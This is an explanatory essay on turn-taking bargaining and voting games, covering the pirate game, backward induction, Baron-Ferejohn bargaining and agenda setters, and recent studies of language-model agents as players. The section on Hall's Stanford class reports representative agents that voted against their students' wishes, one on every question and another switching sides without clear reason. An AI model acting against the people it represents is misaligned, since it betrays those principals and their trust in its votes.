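# How AI agents bargain and vote when proposers take turns and can be voted out

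## The game, the players and the terms

A group that has to divide money or settle on a plan can let its members take turns making proposals. The group votes on each proposal, and if it fails, the next member in line makes one. Economists and political scientists use games like this as simplified models of legislatures and committees, and researchers have recently begun using AI systems as the players.

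In an example game, five agents, A to E, have 100 units to divide. A proposes a division first, say 40 for itself and 15 for each of the others. All five vote. If at least half approve, the division takes effect and the game ends. Otherwise the turn passes to B, then to C, and so on, in an order that everybody knows from the start.

The *proposer* is the participant whose turn it is to put a plan to the vote. In the first round, this is A. The *quorum* is the number of yes votes a plan needs, which is three here. A will vote for its own plan, so it needs two more votes. A and any two supporters form a *minimum winning coalition*, a group with just enough votes to pass a plan. The *fallback* is what each participant receives if no plan ever passes, which is zero here.

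The rules must also specify what happens to A if its plan is defeated. A may stay and vote on B's plan. Under a rule of *removal*, A instead loses its vote and its claim on the money, as in the *pirate game*, a well-known puzzle in which the crew throw a defeated proposer overboard. Removal leaves four agents to share the 100 units and lowers the quorum to two. It also guarantees that some plan eventually passes, because D's own vote is enough once only D and E are left.

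A's vote counts the same as E's, but A has an advantage because the others can only vote yes or no on the plan it proposes. *Agenda power* is the influence that comes from deciding which plans reach a vote, and in what order. In the five-agent game, agenda power moves down the list with the turn to propose. A participant who alone decides which plan the group votes on is an *agenda setter*.

### Working back from the last move

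The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines a game as a situation in which at least one agent can do the best for itself only by anticipating how others will respond. A strategy is a plan that specifies an action for every situation that may arise in the game.

Apt and Simon (2022) describe the ultimatum game in *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information*. Player 1 picks a whole number $x$ from 0 to 100 and proposes to keep that percentage of some good. If Player 2 accepts, the two receive $(x, 100-x)$. If Player 2 refuses, both receive nothing. Player 1's strategy is a single number, while Player 2's is a list of 101 answers, one for each possible offer.

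*Backward induction* solves the game from its last possible move back to its first. Player 2 moves last and gains by accepting any offer above zero, since refusing yields nothing. Player 1 can work this out in advance and so offers as little as possible. Player 2 gets nothing either way from an offer of exactly zero, so could accept or refuse it. Player 1 keeps 100 if Player 2 would accept that offer and 99 otherwise.

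A *best response* is a strategy that gives a player the highest payoff against what the others actually do. In Apt and Simon's notation, a strategy $s_i$ is a best response to the others' strategies $s_{-i}$ if $p_i(s_i, s_{-i}) \geq p_i(s'_i, s_{-i})$ for every alternative $s'_i$, where $p_i$ is player $i$'s payoff. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies. The ultimatum game has many Nash equilibria, and some rest on a threat that a player would regret carrying out. For example, if Player 2's strategy is to refuse anything below 40 and Player 1 offers 40, neither can gain by changing strategy alone. But if an offer of 39 did arrive, Player 2 would lose 39 units by refusing it. A *subgame perfect equilibrium* rules out such threats because it is a set of strategies in which nobody gains by deviating at any point of the game, including points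 that play never reaches. In the ultimatum game, only the two solutions from the previous paragraph are subgame perfect.

In a game with more than one round, a voter compares the present plan with its *continuation value*, which is what it expects to receive if the plan fails. In the ultimatum game this equals the fallback, zero. Suppose instead that Player 2 can make a final counter-offer after a refusal, and that players accept when indifferent. Player 2 would keep all 100 units in that last round, so its continuation value in the first round is 100, though the fallback is still zero for both players. The extra round therefore gives Player 2 the whole prize, which Player 1 would have kept in the ultimatum game.

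Voters make the same comparison in the five-agent game. Voter $i$ votes yes if the offered share $x_i$ is greater than the continuation value $v_i$, and no if it is smaller. A proposer who can calculate every $v_i$ offers the voters with the lowest values just enough to secure a quorum and gives the rest nothing.

### How a language model takes a turn

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue the text it is given, and then trained further to follow instructions. A *language-model agent* is a language model that software calls repeatedly to act for itself or for someone it represents. The model does nothing between calls. Each turn is a new request, and the model can take into account only what the software includes in that request.

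*GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical arrangement, used in a tournament where twelve models played computer-generated betting games in pairs. The model first receives the rules as standing instructions. On each turn, the software adds what a player in that seat could have observed so far and a list of legal actions, and the model must choose one and reply in a fixed machine-readable format. A parser repairs small formatting errors. If it fails, the software plays a random legal action, which happened in at most 0.33% of moves. The models kept no memory from one deal to the next and did not know whom they were playing. In the five-agent game, the prompt would contain the rules, the earlier plans and votes, and the current plan, and the model would reply with a yes or no vote or a proposed division.

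### What the prediction assumes

Backward induction assumes, among other things, that every participant knows what each outcome is worth to every other. This is already doubtful with people and money. A language-model agent's aims come from both its training and its instructions, and an experimenter who writes "maximise your units" into the prompt controls only the instructions. The rest of the prompt can matter as well. In an interview for *A ‘Radical’ Lab Races to Study AI’s Impact on Democracy* (Gilson, 2026), the Stanford political economist Andrew Hall described agents that received either repetitive, thankless tasks or praise and better feedback. The overworked agents expressed more hostility to American capitalism, and the attitude carried over to later agents through notes. Hall added that his group had not yet connected these attitudes to behaviour, so the result is little more than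 a reason to be suspicious about payoffs.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many theorists define utility as whatever an agent's behaviour suggests it consistently acts to make more probable. This definition protects the theory when a model refuses 1 unit out of 100, because it implies that the number in the table was not the model's actual payoff. But if payoffs are inferred from choices, the theory can't predict those choices until someone has observed a good many of them.

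A separate assumption is that participants are self-interested, meaning each weighs only its own share or that of the person it represents. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that language models are surprisingly cooperative in games that reward self-interest and surprisingly poor at games that require coordination. Most of the underlying studies used models that followed a scripted prompt without added reasoning or tools, and the survey notes that newer reasoning models complicate these findings.

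The outcome also depends on how voters choose when they are indifferent. Under the pirate game's usual rules, A keeps 98 of the 100 units, but it keeps all 100 if voters approve any plan that leaves them no worse off. If the prompt doesn't specify how to break ties, the model chooses. Shadarevian and colleagues found that models typically do not randomise their moves as equilibrium play does, and that the strongest model almost always gave the same answer, so a model may break ties consistently. But a proposer can't know beforehand how it will break them.

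The prediction also assumes that no player can make a *commitment*, a promise that its maker cannot later break. If C could commit to refusing anything under 30, A would have to offer C 30 or seek another player's vote, and C's threat, which subgame perfection ruled out, would become effective. People usually need a court or a contract to make such commitments, but an operator can write one into a software agent's code.

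Finally, the players must have common knowledge of rationality, which means that they all reason in this way, know that the others do, know that the others know it, and so on. Aumann (1995), in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality*, proved that if this condition holds in a game of perfect information, where every player knows all previous moves, play reaches the backward-induction outcome. Simultaneous votes do not quite fit that description. If all five agents are about to approve a bad plan, no single voter can stop it, so none gains by voting no, and the plan passes in equilibrium. Analysts usually exclude such cases by assuming that each voter acts as if its own vote were decisive.

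From 1987 on, the economist Ken Binmore argued that rational players need not keep to backward induction once somebody has departed from it. Suppose A makes the predicted offer, and C, who should accept, refuses. B must now propose to a group that includes C. Backward induction tells B to predict C's next vote as though nothing had happened, and it is hard to see why B should. A person's refusal suggests resentment or a different view of the game, but a language-model agent's refusal could also be a formatting error that the software replaced with a random move, and B, seeing only the vote, could not tell. Groups that mix people and models add another difficulty, because people adjust to the kind of opponent they think they face. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) studied this with a guessing contest that put one person among several language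 models, and reports that people expected the models to be both rational and cooperative. Those expectations can conflict in a division game, where the rational offer is a stingy one.

### A chamber of representatives at Stanford

In 2026 Hall taught a class at Stanford's business school in which language-model agents voted on behalf of thirty undergraduates. He describes it in *Training AI to Govern for Us*, a piece from his research lab, Free Systems, written with the class's technical assistant, Piper Fleming, and its course assistant, Madeleine Mayhew. The agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Each student talked to an agent about how they would vote and why. The software saved the answers in a file and copied it word for word into the agent's instructions, without any retraining of the model.

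The students had earlier voted on ten real shareholder proposals, without knowing what the answers were for. The agents matched their students' votes 62% of the time, while coin tosses would have matched about half. Two agents matched all ten votes. Both belonged to students who had made the conversation difficult, one by demanding the hardest questions and the other by telling the agent to argue back.

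A week later the agents met in a virtual chamber to vote on the three proposals that had divided the class most. Each agent had 100 tokens and could make public statements and offer tokens for votes. On every turn an agent received the full history, the current tally, the deals on offer and its token balance. Once an agent accepted a deal, the code fixed its vote, whatever the model wrote afterwards. The agents could therefore make binding commitments, which the standard prediction excludes. The teachers chose the three proposals and kept the agenda power, so no agent acted as a proposer.

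The agents bargained badly. Many spent tokens on agents that were already voting their way instead of on those they needed to win over. One voted against its student on every question, struck no deals and gave no clear reason. Another switched sides on the proposal its student cared about most, also without a clear reason. One agent seemed to bargain well, selling its vote on the question its student cared least about and spending the proceeds on the other two, though Hall acknowledges that this may have been a fluke.

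Hall leaves the cause of the pointless bribery open. The agents may have reasoned poorly under pressure, or may not have understood majority voting well enough to see whose vote mattered. He also stresses that the tokens were connected to nothing real. This is again the problem of unknown payoffs, because an agent with no use for tokens loses nothing by wasting them. The files recorded how students would vote but rarely how much they cared or what they would trade away, so the agents lacked the information they needed to trade votes. All this comes from a single live run with one model, so it is good evidence that such failures occur but not of how often. Hall wants twenty more runs with the settings varied.

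Hall had earlier run a chamber in which agents did propose policies, dividing a pool of tokens too small to meet all their goals. After twelve sessions, their constitution had grown from under 200 words to almost 10,000, and they spent nearly all their shared time on procedural amendments.

### Solving the game, playing the solution, and being paid for it

An agent that pays for votes it already has might be unable to work out the right move, might work it out but do something else, or might be making a move that would work against different opponents. It is rarely possible to tell which from a transcript of votes alone.

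Solving the game takes calculation, but a model can also get the right answer by recalling it. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) reports perfect accuracy on textbook games and a sharp drop on newly generated ones. Calculation seems learnable, since training on small games with solved examples raised the success rate on larger, unseen games from 2% to 61%. The pirate game is also a textbook puzzle, so answering "98" is little evidence that a model can calculate unless it can also solve versions with a different quorum or rule for ties.

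Language models do not always play a game's solution. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) describes a "belief-action gap", in which models hold a belief about the hidden facts of a game, such as the opponent's type, but do not reliably turn it into the best choice. In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025), reasoning models could solve analytically clear games but struggled when they had to infer what others were thinking. Models also differ a lot. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) ordered games by how directly theory prescribes a move. GPT-OSS scored near the ceiling throughout, while three other models scored lower and declined along that order.

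How well a player does by following the solution depends on who else is playing. On 27 games that Shadarevian and colleagues could solve exactly, five frontier models broke even against equilibrium play, within sampling error, and the three weakest lost 0.88 chips a deal. The researchers also set models against fixed, scripted opponents and scored them from 0, the worst possible response, to 1, the best. The stronger models could exploit these opponents when the prompt disclosed the opponent's strategy, but did less well without it. GPT-5.4 scored 1.02 with the description (the excess is sampling error) and 0.81 without it, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 1.01 and 0.71. Llama 3.3 70B, the weakest model, scored 0.53 both times, so it got no measurable benefit from the description.

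Those were two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. In such games, equilibrium play cannot lose when averaged over both seats, whatever the opponent does. Bargaining has no such guarantee. Against a responder who refuses anything below 30, the equilibrium offer of 1 earns nothing, and the best response is to offer 30 and keep 70. Under removal, a proposer who makes this mistake also loses its seat. Results from *self-play*, a test in which copies of one model fill all the roles, therefore need careful interpretation, because other players may immediately reject an offer that every copy accepts.

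## What game theory predicts when a rejected proposer is removed

The pirate game adds removal to the five-agent division game. Pirates A to E divide 100 gold coins. A plan passes with at least half the votes, and if it fails, the crew throw the proposer overboard. The pirates can't split a coin, and they can't agree to reject a plan together because no pirate trusts another to keep a private bargain.

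Each pirate's first priority is to stay alive, and its second is to get as many coins as possible. If it would survive with the same number of coins in two outcomes, it prefers the one in which more of the others go overboard.

The usual reference for the game is *A Puzzle for Pirates*, Stewart's 1999 column in *Scientific American*. Stewart wrote that the puzzle had already been circulating for at least ten years. A version appeared in Bruce Talbot Coram's 1996 chapter *Second Best Theories and the Implications for Institutional Design*, on whether people who design political institutions can ignore small changes in the rules. The game has since been used as a job interview question and, in *How Far Are We on the Decision-Making of LLMs?* (2024), as a test for language models.

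### From two pirates to ten

In *Are You Smarter Than Google?* (2015), a post on his blog The Big Questions, the economist Steve Landsburg works through the solution by finding the smallest number of coins that will make each pirate vote yes. A pirate who would get the same number of coins either way votes no, because pirates enjoy seeing the proposer go overboard. To win a pirate's vote, the proposer must therefore offer one coin more than the pirate's continuation value, which is the number of coins the pirate would get if the proposal failed.

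If only D and E remain, D's own vote is half of the total, so D keeps all 100 coins.

With three left, C needs one vote besides its own. D will vote against C's proposal because D can take everything if C is removed. E would get nothing from D, so one coin is enough to win E's vote. C therefore proposes 99 coins for itself, none for D and one for E.

With four left, B also needs one other vote. If B's plan fails, C will get 99, D nothing and E 1, so to vote for the plan they would need at least 100, 1 and 2 respectively. D needs the least, so B proposes 99 for B, 1 for D and nothing for C or E.

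A needs three of the five votes, including its own. If A's plan fails, B will get 99 coins, D one, and C and E nothing. C's and E's votes are therefore the cheapest to win, at one coin each. A proposes to keep 98 coins, give one each to C and E, and give nothing to B and D. The plan passes by three votes to two.

With ten pirates, the same steps give the first pirate 96 coins and the third, fifth, seventh and ninth one coin each. The payments alternate because a pirate who would get nothing from the next proposer will vote yes for one coin, while a pirate the next proposer would pay needs two. Each proposer therefore pays the pirates whom the next would leave out. For any $n$ up to 200, the first of $n$ pirates needs $\lceil n/2 \rceil$ votes including its own and keeps $101 - \lceil n/2 \rceil$ coins.

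Each pirate's share therefore depends on how many others are ahead of it. E gets nothing in a group of two, a coin in a group of three, nothing in a group of four and a coin in a group of five. If one more pirate joined the front of the line, C and E would both lose their coins.

The derivation also relies on the usual assumption that each pirate votes as if its own vote were decisive. In a later post on The Big Questions, Landsburg says he taught the ten-pirate answer for years before a student pointed out that other equilibria exist without this assumption. In one of them, the first pirate keeps all 100 coins because the nine others vote yes, even though they all want the plan to fail. It is hard to see how they would arrive at this. Taking the votes one at a time, in public, would rule it out, because an opponent whose vote might still matter would vote no.

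### Changing one rule at a time

Suppose a plan needs more than half the votes, so that a tie defeats it. With two pirates left, D now needs E's vote, but no offer can win it. E will take all 100 coins once D is gone, so even if D offers all 100, E still prefers to see D go overboard. To avoid reaching that stage, D votes for anything C proposes, and C keeps all 100 coins.

B now needs two votes besides its own. D and E would get nothing under C's proposal, so B offers them one coin each. A also needs two other votes. C would get nothing under B's proposal, so its vote costs one coin, while D's and E's votes cost two each. A therefore offers one coin to C and two to either D or E.

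| Pirates left | A tie passes the plan | A tie defeats the plan |
|---|---|---|
| D, E | 100, 0 | D goes overboard whatever it offers |
| C, D, E | 99, 0, 1 | 100, 0, 0 |
| B, C, D, E | 99, 0, 1, 0 | 98, 0, 1, 1 |
| A, B, C, D, E | 98, 0, 1, 0, 1 | 97, 0, 1, 2, 0 or 97, 0, 1, 0, 2 |

The stricter rule costs A only one coin, but it leaves A with two equally good plans. That complicates bargaining for a sixth pirate who proposes before A and needs three other votes. The sixth pirate could buy B's vote for one coin and C's for two. The third vote has to come from D or E, and neither knows whether A would pay it two coins or nothing. If both expect A to choose between them with equal odds, each has a continuation value of one coin and would sell its vote for two, so the sixth pirate keeps 95. Ottaway (2003), in *Polya's Paragon*, avoids probabilities by having proposers pay more than the most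 a voter might get next. The third vote then costs three coins, and the sixth pirate keeps 94.

Ottaway also considers pirates who would rather see a proposer die than save their own lives. D then votes against a plan from C that gives it nothing, even though D will die if the plan fails, so C must give D one coin. With five pirates and 100 coins, the only solution under this change is 97, 0, 1, 0, 2.

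Math is Fun's *5 Pirates Version 2 Puzzle* takes away the proposer's vote and lets a plan pass if at least half of the others approve. This requires the same number of votes from the others as the rule that a tie defeats the plan. The published answer is again 97, 0, 1, 0, 2. It assumes that C would give D a coin if C were the proposer, because D might be able to save itself by offering E everything.

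Changing how indifferent voters vote has a larger effect. If a tie passes the plan and indifferent voters vote yes, E accepts an offer of zero coins from C, because E would also get nothing if D proposed. The one-coin payments disappear at every stage, and A keeps all 100 coins. A gives up two coins in the five-pirate game, and four in the ten-pirate game, only because indifferent pirates are assumed to prefer throwing the proposer overboard.

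### What removal does to the price of a vote

A smaller game shows the effect of removal. A, B and C propose in that order, and a plan passes if more than half of the players still in the game vote for it, which is two out of three at the start. Players who are indifferent vote against the plan. If every plan fails, everyone gets nothing.

If rejected proposers are not removed, all three players can still vote in the last round. C then needs one other vote and can get it by offering A or B one coin, since both would otherwise get nothing. In the round before, B also needs one other vote and offers A one coin, or two if C would have given A one in the last round. C would get nothing from B's proposal, so in the first round A can win C's vote by offering one coin. A keeps 99 coins, B gets none, and C gets one.

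If A's proposal is rejected, A is removed and B must make an offer to C. B then needs both votes, but C refuses every offer because C can take all 100 coins once B is gone. B can survive only by approving A's plan, however the coins are split. So A offers B and C nothing and keeps all 100 coins.

The two results differ by only one coin, but A's cheapest vote is C's without removal and B's with it. Without removal, B's vote costs the most, because B will keep 98 or 99 coins if A's proposal fails. With removal, B would give up coins to avoid having to propose, so A gets B's vote for free.

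This result depends on B wanting to avoid removal. If B cares only about coins, it gets nothing either way and refuses, so A has to pay it a coin and the split is 99, 1, 0. An experimenter who tells software agents only to maximise their coins has set up this second game rather than the pirate game.

The result also depends on the quorum shrinking with the group. Suppose the rules always require two yes votes, and that C, left alone, can pass nothing and gets nothing. B could then buy C's vote for one coin, so B would have no reason to fear its turn to propose. A would have to offer C two coins and would keep 98, one fewer than without removal. So removal doesn't always help the first proposer, but it does when it leaves the next one unable to pass a plan.

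### More than 200 pirates

When a tied vote passes the plan and there are plenty of coins, no proposer is in danger and nobody votes yes out of fear. That changes when there are too few coins for the number of pirates. Stephen Omohundro, who sent Stewart the puzzle in 1998, asked what happens when 500 pirates divide the 100 coins.

In Stewart's numbering, pirate 500 proposes first and pirate 1 last. The familiar pattern holds through pirate 200, who needs 100 votes, buys 99 of them and keeps one coin.

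Pirate 201 needs 101 votes. It has its own vote and can buy 100 more from the odd-numbered pirates 1 to 199, who would get nothing if pirate 200 proposed. Pirate 201 survives but keeps no coins. Pirate 202 also needs 101 votes and has to spend all 100 coins. It can choose among 101 recipients, the even-numbered pirates up to 200 and pirate 201, so its plan is no longer unique.

Pirate 203 needs 102 votes. Its own vote and 100 bought ones make 101, so it goes overboard whatever it proposes.

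Pirate 204 also needs 102 votes, but it gets pirate 203's without paying, because pirate 203 will die if it ever has to propose. With its own vote and 100 bought ones, pirate 204 reaches 102. Pirate 205 has no unpaid supporters. Pirates 203 and 204 are both safe once pirate 204 proposes, so they would rather see pirate 205 die. That leaves pirate 205 with 101 votes when it needs 103. Pirates 206 and 207 each fall one vote short, even with the votes of the doomed pirates below them. Pirate 208 has three such votes, from pirates 205, 206 and 207, and reaches the 104 it needs.

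The general pattern follows from counting votes. Suppose pirate $200 + m$ is safe and the next safe pirate is $k$ places further up. The $k - 1$ pirates in between are doomed and vote yes for free. Together with its own vote and the 100 it can buy, the proposer has

$$1 + (k - 1) + 100 = 100 + k$$

votes, and it needs half of $200 + m + k$, which is $100 + (m + k)/2$. It has enough once $k$ reaches $m$, so the next safe pirate is number $200 + 2m$. Starting from $m = 1$, the safe numbers are 201, 202, 204, 208, 216, 232, 264, 328 and 456, each of them 200 plus a power of two.

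In a crew of 500, the first proposer needs 250 votes but has only 144, made up of its own, 43 free ones and 100 bought ones. The first 44 proposers drown. Pirate 456 then survives with no gold, because its own vote, 127 free ones and 100 bought ones add up to exactly half of 456. By the same calculation, a crew of 711 would lose 255 pirates before agreeing on a plan, while a crew of 712 would lose none. Gaps between the crew sizes at which the first proposer survives also appear when a tie defeats the plan. Ottaway found that with only ten bars of gold, the fourteenth pirate is the first with no plan that is sure to pass, but the fifteenth has one.

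### One voter who does not conform

These answers all assume that a voter accepts one coin when the alternative is none. Suppose one of the five pirates refuses anything below 20, perhaps out of pride or because an operator coded that limit into an agent. If everybody knows this, A can solve the game again using the number of coins each vote now requires. As in Stewart's version, a tie passes the plan.

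| Who refuses less than 20 | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 98 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 97 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 96 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| E | 97 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| C, D and E | 60 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

If only one voter refuses small offers, A has to spend one or two more coins, but the voter who refuses gains nothing because A buys a different vote. C or E would lose the coin it would otherwise have received. If D refuses, E benefits, because B could no longer buy D's vote cheaply and would have to pay E two coins, so A has to offer E three. Refusing small offers benefits voters only when enough of them do it that A can't buy other votes cheaply instead.

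A does much worse if it doesn't know. If E is the stubborn one and A makes the standard offer of 98, 0, 1, 0, 1, only A and C vote yes, and A is thrown overboard. The plan 97, 0, 1, 2, 0 would have passed whether or not E was stubborn. Even a proposer who cares only about coins should switch to that plan once the chance that E is stubborn exceeds 1 in 98, and a pirate who puts survival first should switch if there is any chance of it.

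If the others know that one of C, D and E is stubborn, but A can't tell which, the cheapest plan that is sure to pass is 94, 0, 1, 2, 3. A buys one more vote than a minimum winning coalition needs and keeps four fewer coins than under the standard plan.

Doubts about a later proposer change the prices too, even if every voter is ordinary. Suppose the voters see a one-in-four chance that B, if its turn came, would split the coins equally, 25 each. C and E would otherwise get nothing from B, so each expects 6.25 coins on average and has a price of seven. D's price is eight, so A does best by paying C and E seven coins each and keeping 86.

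Suppose the voters think B might be too greedy and be thrown overboard, in which case C would propose and keep 99 coins. If the chance of this is one in ten, C's continuation value is 9.9 coins, so one coin no longer buys its vote and the standard plan fails. The plan fails whenever voters put the chance above 1 in 99, or about 1%. A could still keep 98 coins by paying D and E one coin each, but only if A notices that C's vote now costs more than D's.

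Experiments with people suggest that doubts of this size are reasonable. *King of the Hill* (Dufwenberg and Van Essen, 2016) tested backward induction at the University of Alabama with a game in which players in a line take turns. Each player either charges a hill and becomes king, or stays idle and ends the game. The final king earns $8, a king dethroned by a later player earns nothing, and everyone else earns $4. The last player should charge, since nobody is left to dethrone them. The player before should therefore stay idle, the one before that should charge, and so on.

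The students wrote down what they would do in each position. With two players, 33 of 38 gave the full solution (87%). With three players, 5 of 21 did (24%), and with four players, 4 of 21 did (19%). Playing the two-player game first raised the three-player figure to 59% and the four-player figure to 43%. The most common answer in the three-player game was to stay idle in every position but the last, which guarantees that nobody dethrones you.

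These samples are small, but the game offers favourable conditions for backward induction. Kaushik Basu and Phil Reny first objected in the mid-1980s, as Binmore also did, that a player who has already departed from the solution may do so again. This objection doesn't apply here because each player moves only once. Players can also have considerable doubt about each other, since each should follow the solution as long as the next player is at least 50% likely to. In the pirate game, by contrast, a chance of little more than 1% that B fails gives C reason to vote against the standard plan. Removal takes a mistaken proposer out of the game, but pirates who have voted oddly remain and will vote again.

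People who depart from the equilibrium may be failing to calculate it, or they may care about fairness. Johnson, Camerer and colleagues (2002), in *Detecting Failures of Backward Induction*, separated these explanations using a three-round bargaining game where the equilibrium offer was $1.25 and an equal split was $2.50. People offered $2.11 to other people and $1.84 to robots that they knew would play the equilibrium. After a lesson in backward induction, they offered the robots $1.22. People have little reason to be fair to a robot, so the first drop of 27 cents roughly measures the effect of fairness, and the further drop of 62 cents suggests a failure to calculate. Records of which amounts people looked at support this, since people without the lesson didn't examine the later rounds in the order or for the length of time that backward induction requires.

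A proposer facing untrained people therefore has two reasons to offer more than one coin. Some voters will refuse an insulting offer, and others won't realize that waiting will get them nothing better. A lesson in backward induction might change the second group's votes, but A has to make its offer before it knows which kind each voter is.

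## What the right to propose is worth when the proposer stays

In most committees, a member whose plan fails keeps its seat, votes on the next plan, and may later propose another. The standard model of this kind of bargaining comes from David Baron and John Ferejohn's 1989 article *Bargaining in Legislatures*.

### Proposers drawn by lot

In the Baron-Ferejohn model, an odd number of players, $n$, divide a prize by majority vote. Each round, a lottery picks a proposer, with every player equally likely to be chosen. If the proposal fails, a new round begins, and the same player may be picked again. A share received one round later is worth δ times as much, where the discount factor δ lies between 0 and 1. If δ is 0.9, each failed vote reduces the value of every share by 10%.

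The game can go on forever, so backward induction has no last move to start from. Baron and Ferejohn instead looked for a stationary equilibrium, in which players behave the same way in every round whatever happened before. All players are in the same position before a lottery, and the plan that follows it passes, so each expects $1/n$ of the prize. A voter who rejects the present plan has to wait a round for that, which makes its continuation value $\delta/n$. The proposer needs $(n-1)/2$ votes besides its own. It picks that many players at random, pays each of them $\delta/n$, and keeps

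$$1 - \delta\,\frac{n-1}{2n}.$$

With three players, if delay doesn't reduce the prize's value, the proposer gives one player a third of the prize and keeps two-thirds. With five players, it gives two players a fifth each and keeps 60%. Its share stays above half however large the group is.

If the rules require unanimity, the proposer has to give a share to all $n-1$ other players and keeps $1 - \delta(n-1)/n$. If delay doesn't reduce the value of a share ($\delta = 1$), this is an equal split.

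| Players | δ | Proposer's share, majority | Proposer's share, unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 67% | 33% |
| 3 | 0.9 | 70% | 40% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 20% |
| 5 | 0.9 | 64% | 28% |

The right to propose is worth the difference between the proposer's share and the share each of the others can expect. Under majority rule, the proposer offers each of the others $\delta/n$ for its vote with probability 1/2, so each expects $\delta/2n$. The difference is $1 - \delta/2$, whatever the size of the group. Under unanimity, it is $1 - \delta$. If agents value later payoffs as much as immediate ones ($\delta = 1$), the right to propose is worth half the prize under majority rule and nothing under unanimity.

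Players who can influence the lottery will compete to win it. Fu, Wu and Zhu (2024), in *Orchestrating Organizational Politics*, add this contest to the model and let a designer choose the quorum. If the quorum is one, the proposer's own vote passes the plan, so the winner of the contest takes the whole prize. They find that this rule is best for a designer who can also handicap the contestants, even one who cares only about giving everyone the same chance to propose. The proof assumes that extra effort never harms the designer, which is plausible when employees compete by working harder but less so when committee members compete by lobbying the chair.

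### When everyone knows who proposes next

In the Baron-Ferejohn model, a proposer has to offer a large share to win a vote because any voter might be the next proposer. When the order of proposers is known, most voters know they won't be next, so they will accept less.

*Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* (Agranov, Ali and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three players and three rounds. A proposes first, B second and C third, and two votes pass a plan. Suppose they are dividing 100 units, the fallbacks are 20 for A, 30 for B and 50 for C, and indifferent voters vote yes. A seems to need a larger offer to win C's vote than B's, because C has the highest fallback.

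If the game reaches the last round, C wins A's vote by offering 20 units, which is less than B would require. C keeps 80 and B gets nothing. In the round before, B also offers A 20, because C would require 80. B keeps 80 and C gets nothing. C's continuation value in the first round is therefore zero, so A can win C's vote with an offer of zero and keep all 100 units.

B excludes C because C would be in a strong position in the last round, so A can win C's vote with a small offer. Lee and Sethi describe a similar effect when the order of proposers is still uncertain, in *Recognition probability in legislative bargaining*. A player who is more likely than others to propose can end up worse off, because other proposers may leave that player out of their coalitions.

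Ali, Bernheim and Fan (2019), in *Predictability and Power in Legislative Bargaining*, show that the first proposer can take everything even if players see only one round ahead. Let λ be the smallest share that any proposer keeps in equilibrium, and suppose that everyone can rule out more than half the players as the next proposer. The next proposer will keep at least λ, so at most $1-\lambda$ is left for all the others. The current proposer can find $(n-1)/2$ other players who will not propose next, and their votes together cost at most $\delta(1-\lambda)$. Every proposer therefore keeps at least $1 - \delta(1-\lambda)$, including the one who keeps only λ:

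$$\lambda \geq 1 - \delta + \delta\lambda.$$

When δ is below 1, this is possible only if λ = 1. More generally, if a plan needs $q$ votes, players must be able to rule out at least $q$ players.

A lottery meets this condition if its organisers draw each proposer one round early and publish the result. In a group of three where delay doesn't reduce the prize's value, that announcement alone would raise the current proposer's share from two-thirds to the whole prize. Ruling out only one of the three players as the next proposer isn't enough to give the current proposer everything.

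The argument fails when the vote must be unanimous, because the proposer can't leave out the player who proposes next. In the pirate game, however, the order is known and a proposer doesn't need every vote. The three-player comparison in the previous section suggests that the first pirate would do almost as well if rejected proposers stayed in the game.

In this model, publishing a committee's order of business concentrates power, even though it looks fair. Letting members amend a plan before the vote may not help much, because a proposer who can predict the order has to share only with the first member who could amend it.

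### A single agenda setter

A group may also let only one participant, such as a chair, make proposals. Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal analysed this case in 1978. In their model, this participant, called the agenda setter, makes one proposal, and a fallback policy applies if the voters reject it.

Suppose a committee has to choose a budget between 0 and 100, and each member prefers figures closer to its own ideal. The median member wants 50. The setter wants 90, and the budget will stay at 20 if the plan fails. Because 20 and 80 are equally far from 50, the median member will accept anything from 20 to 80. Members who want more than 50 also prefer 80 to 20. The setter therefore proposes 80, and the plan passes.

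If $m$ is the median member's ideal and $f$ is the fallback, the most distant plan that a majority will accept is $2m - f$, a limit that Gersbach and Valkanova (2026) use in *Voting with Random Proposers*. With a fallback of 40, the setter could get no more than 60. With a fallback of 5, the limit would be 95, so the setter could get the 90 it wants. The setter therefore gains from a fallback that most voters dislike. But if the fallback were 60, a majority would accept only plans between 40 and 60, and the setter would leave the budget at 60.

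### The same setter, several proposals

A second proposal doesn't help this setter. Once 80 is the fallback, a majority will accept only figures between 20 and 80, and the setter likes none of them better than 80.

*Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) shows that the limit disappears in many problems where the policies can't be ordered along a line. In its model, the setter makes a proposal in each of a fixed number of rounds. The winner of each vote becomes the fallback for the next, and only the last winner takes effect. In one example, three voters choose among four policies, the setter has no vote, and the starting fallback is z.

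| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setter | w | x | y | z |
| Voter 1 | z | w | x | y |
| Voter 2 | x | y | z | w |
| Voter 3 | y | z | w | x |

All three voters prefer z to w, yet with three rounds the setter gets w.

In the last round, the setter proposes the policy it likes best among those that a majority prefers to the current fallback. This moves the policy from z to y, from y to x, or from x to w. With two rounds left, the setter can make two such moves, from z to x or from y to w.

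In the first round, the setter proposes y. If y passes, the remaining two rounds lead to w. If it fails, they lead from z to x. Voters 1 and 3 prefer w to x, so they vote yes, and for the same reason they approve x in the second round and w in the third. Voter 3 votes for x, although it likes that policy least, because it knows that w will replace it in the third round.

Voters 1 and 3 would both do better if they agreed to reject everything and keep z. But in the last round the setter would offer y, voter 3's favourite, and voters 2 and 3 would accept it, leaving voter 1 with its worst outcome. The agreement fails because voter 3 can't commit to refusing y.

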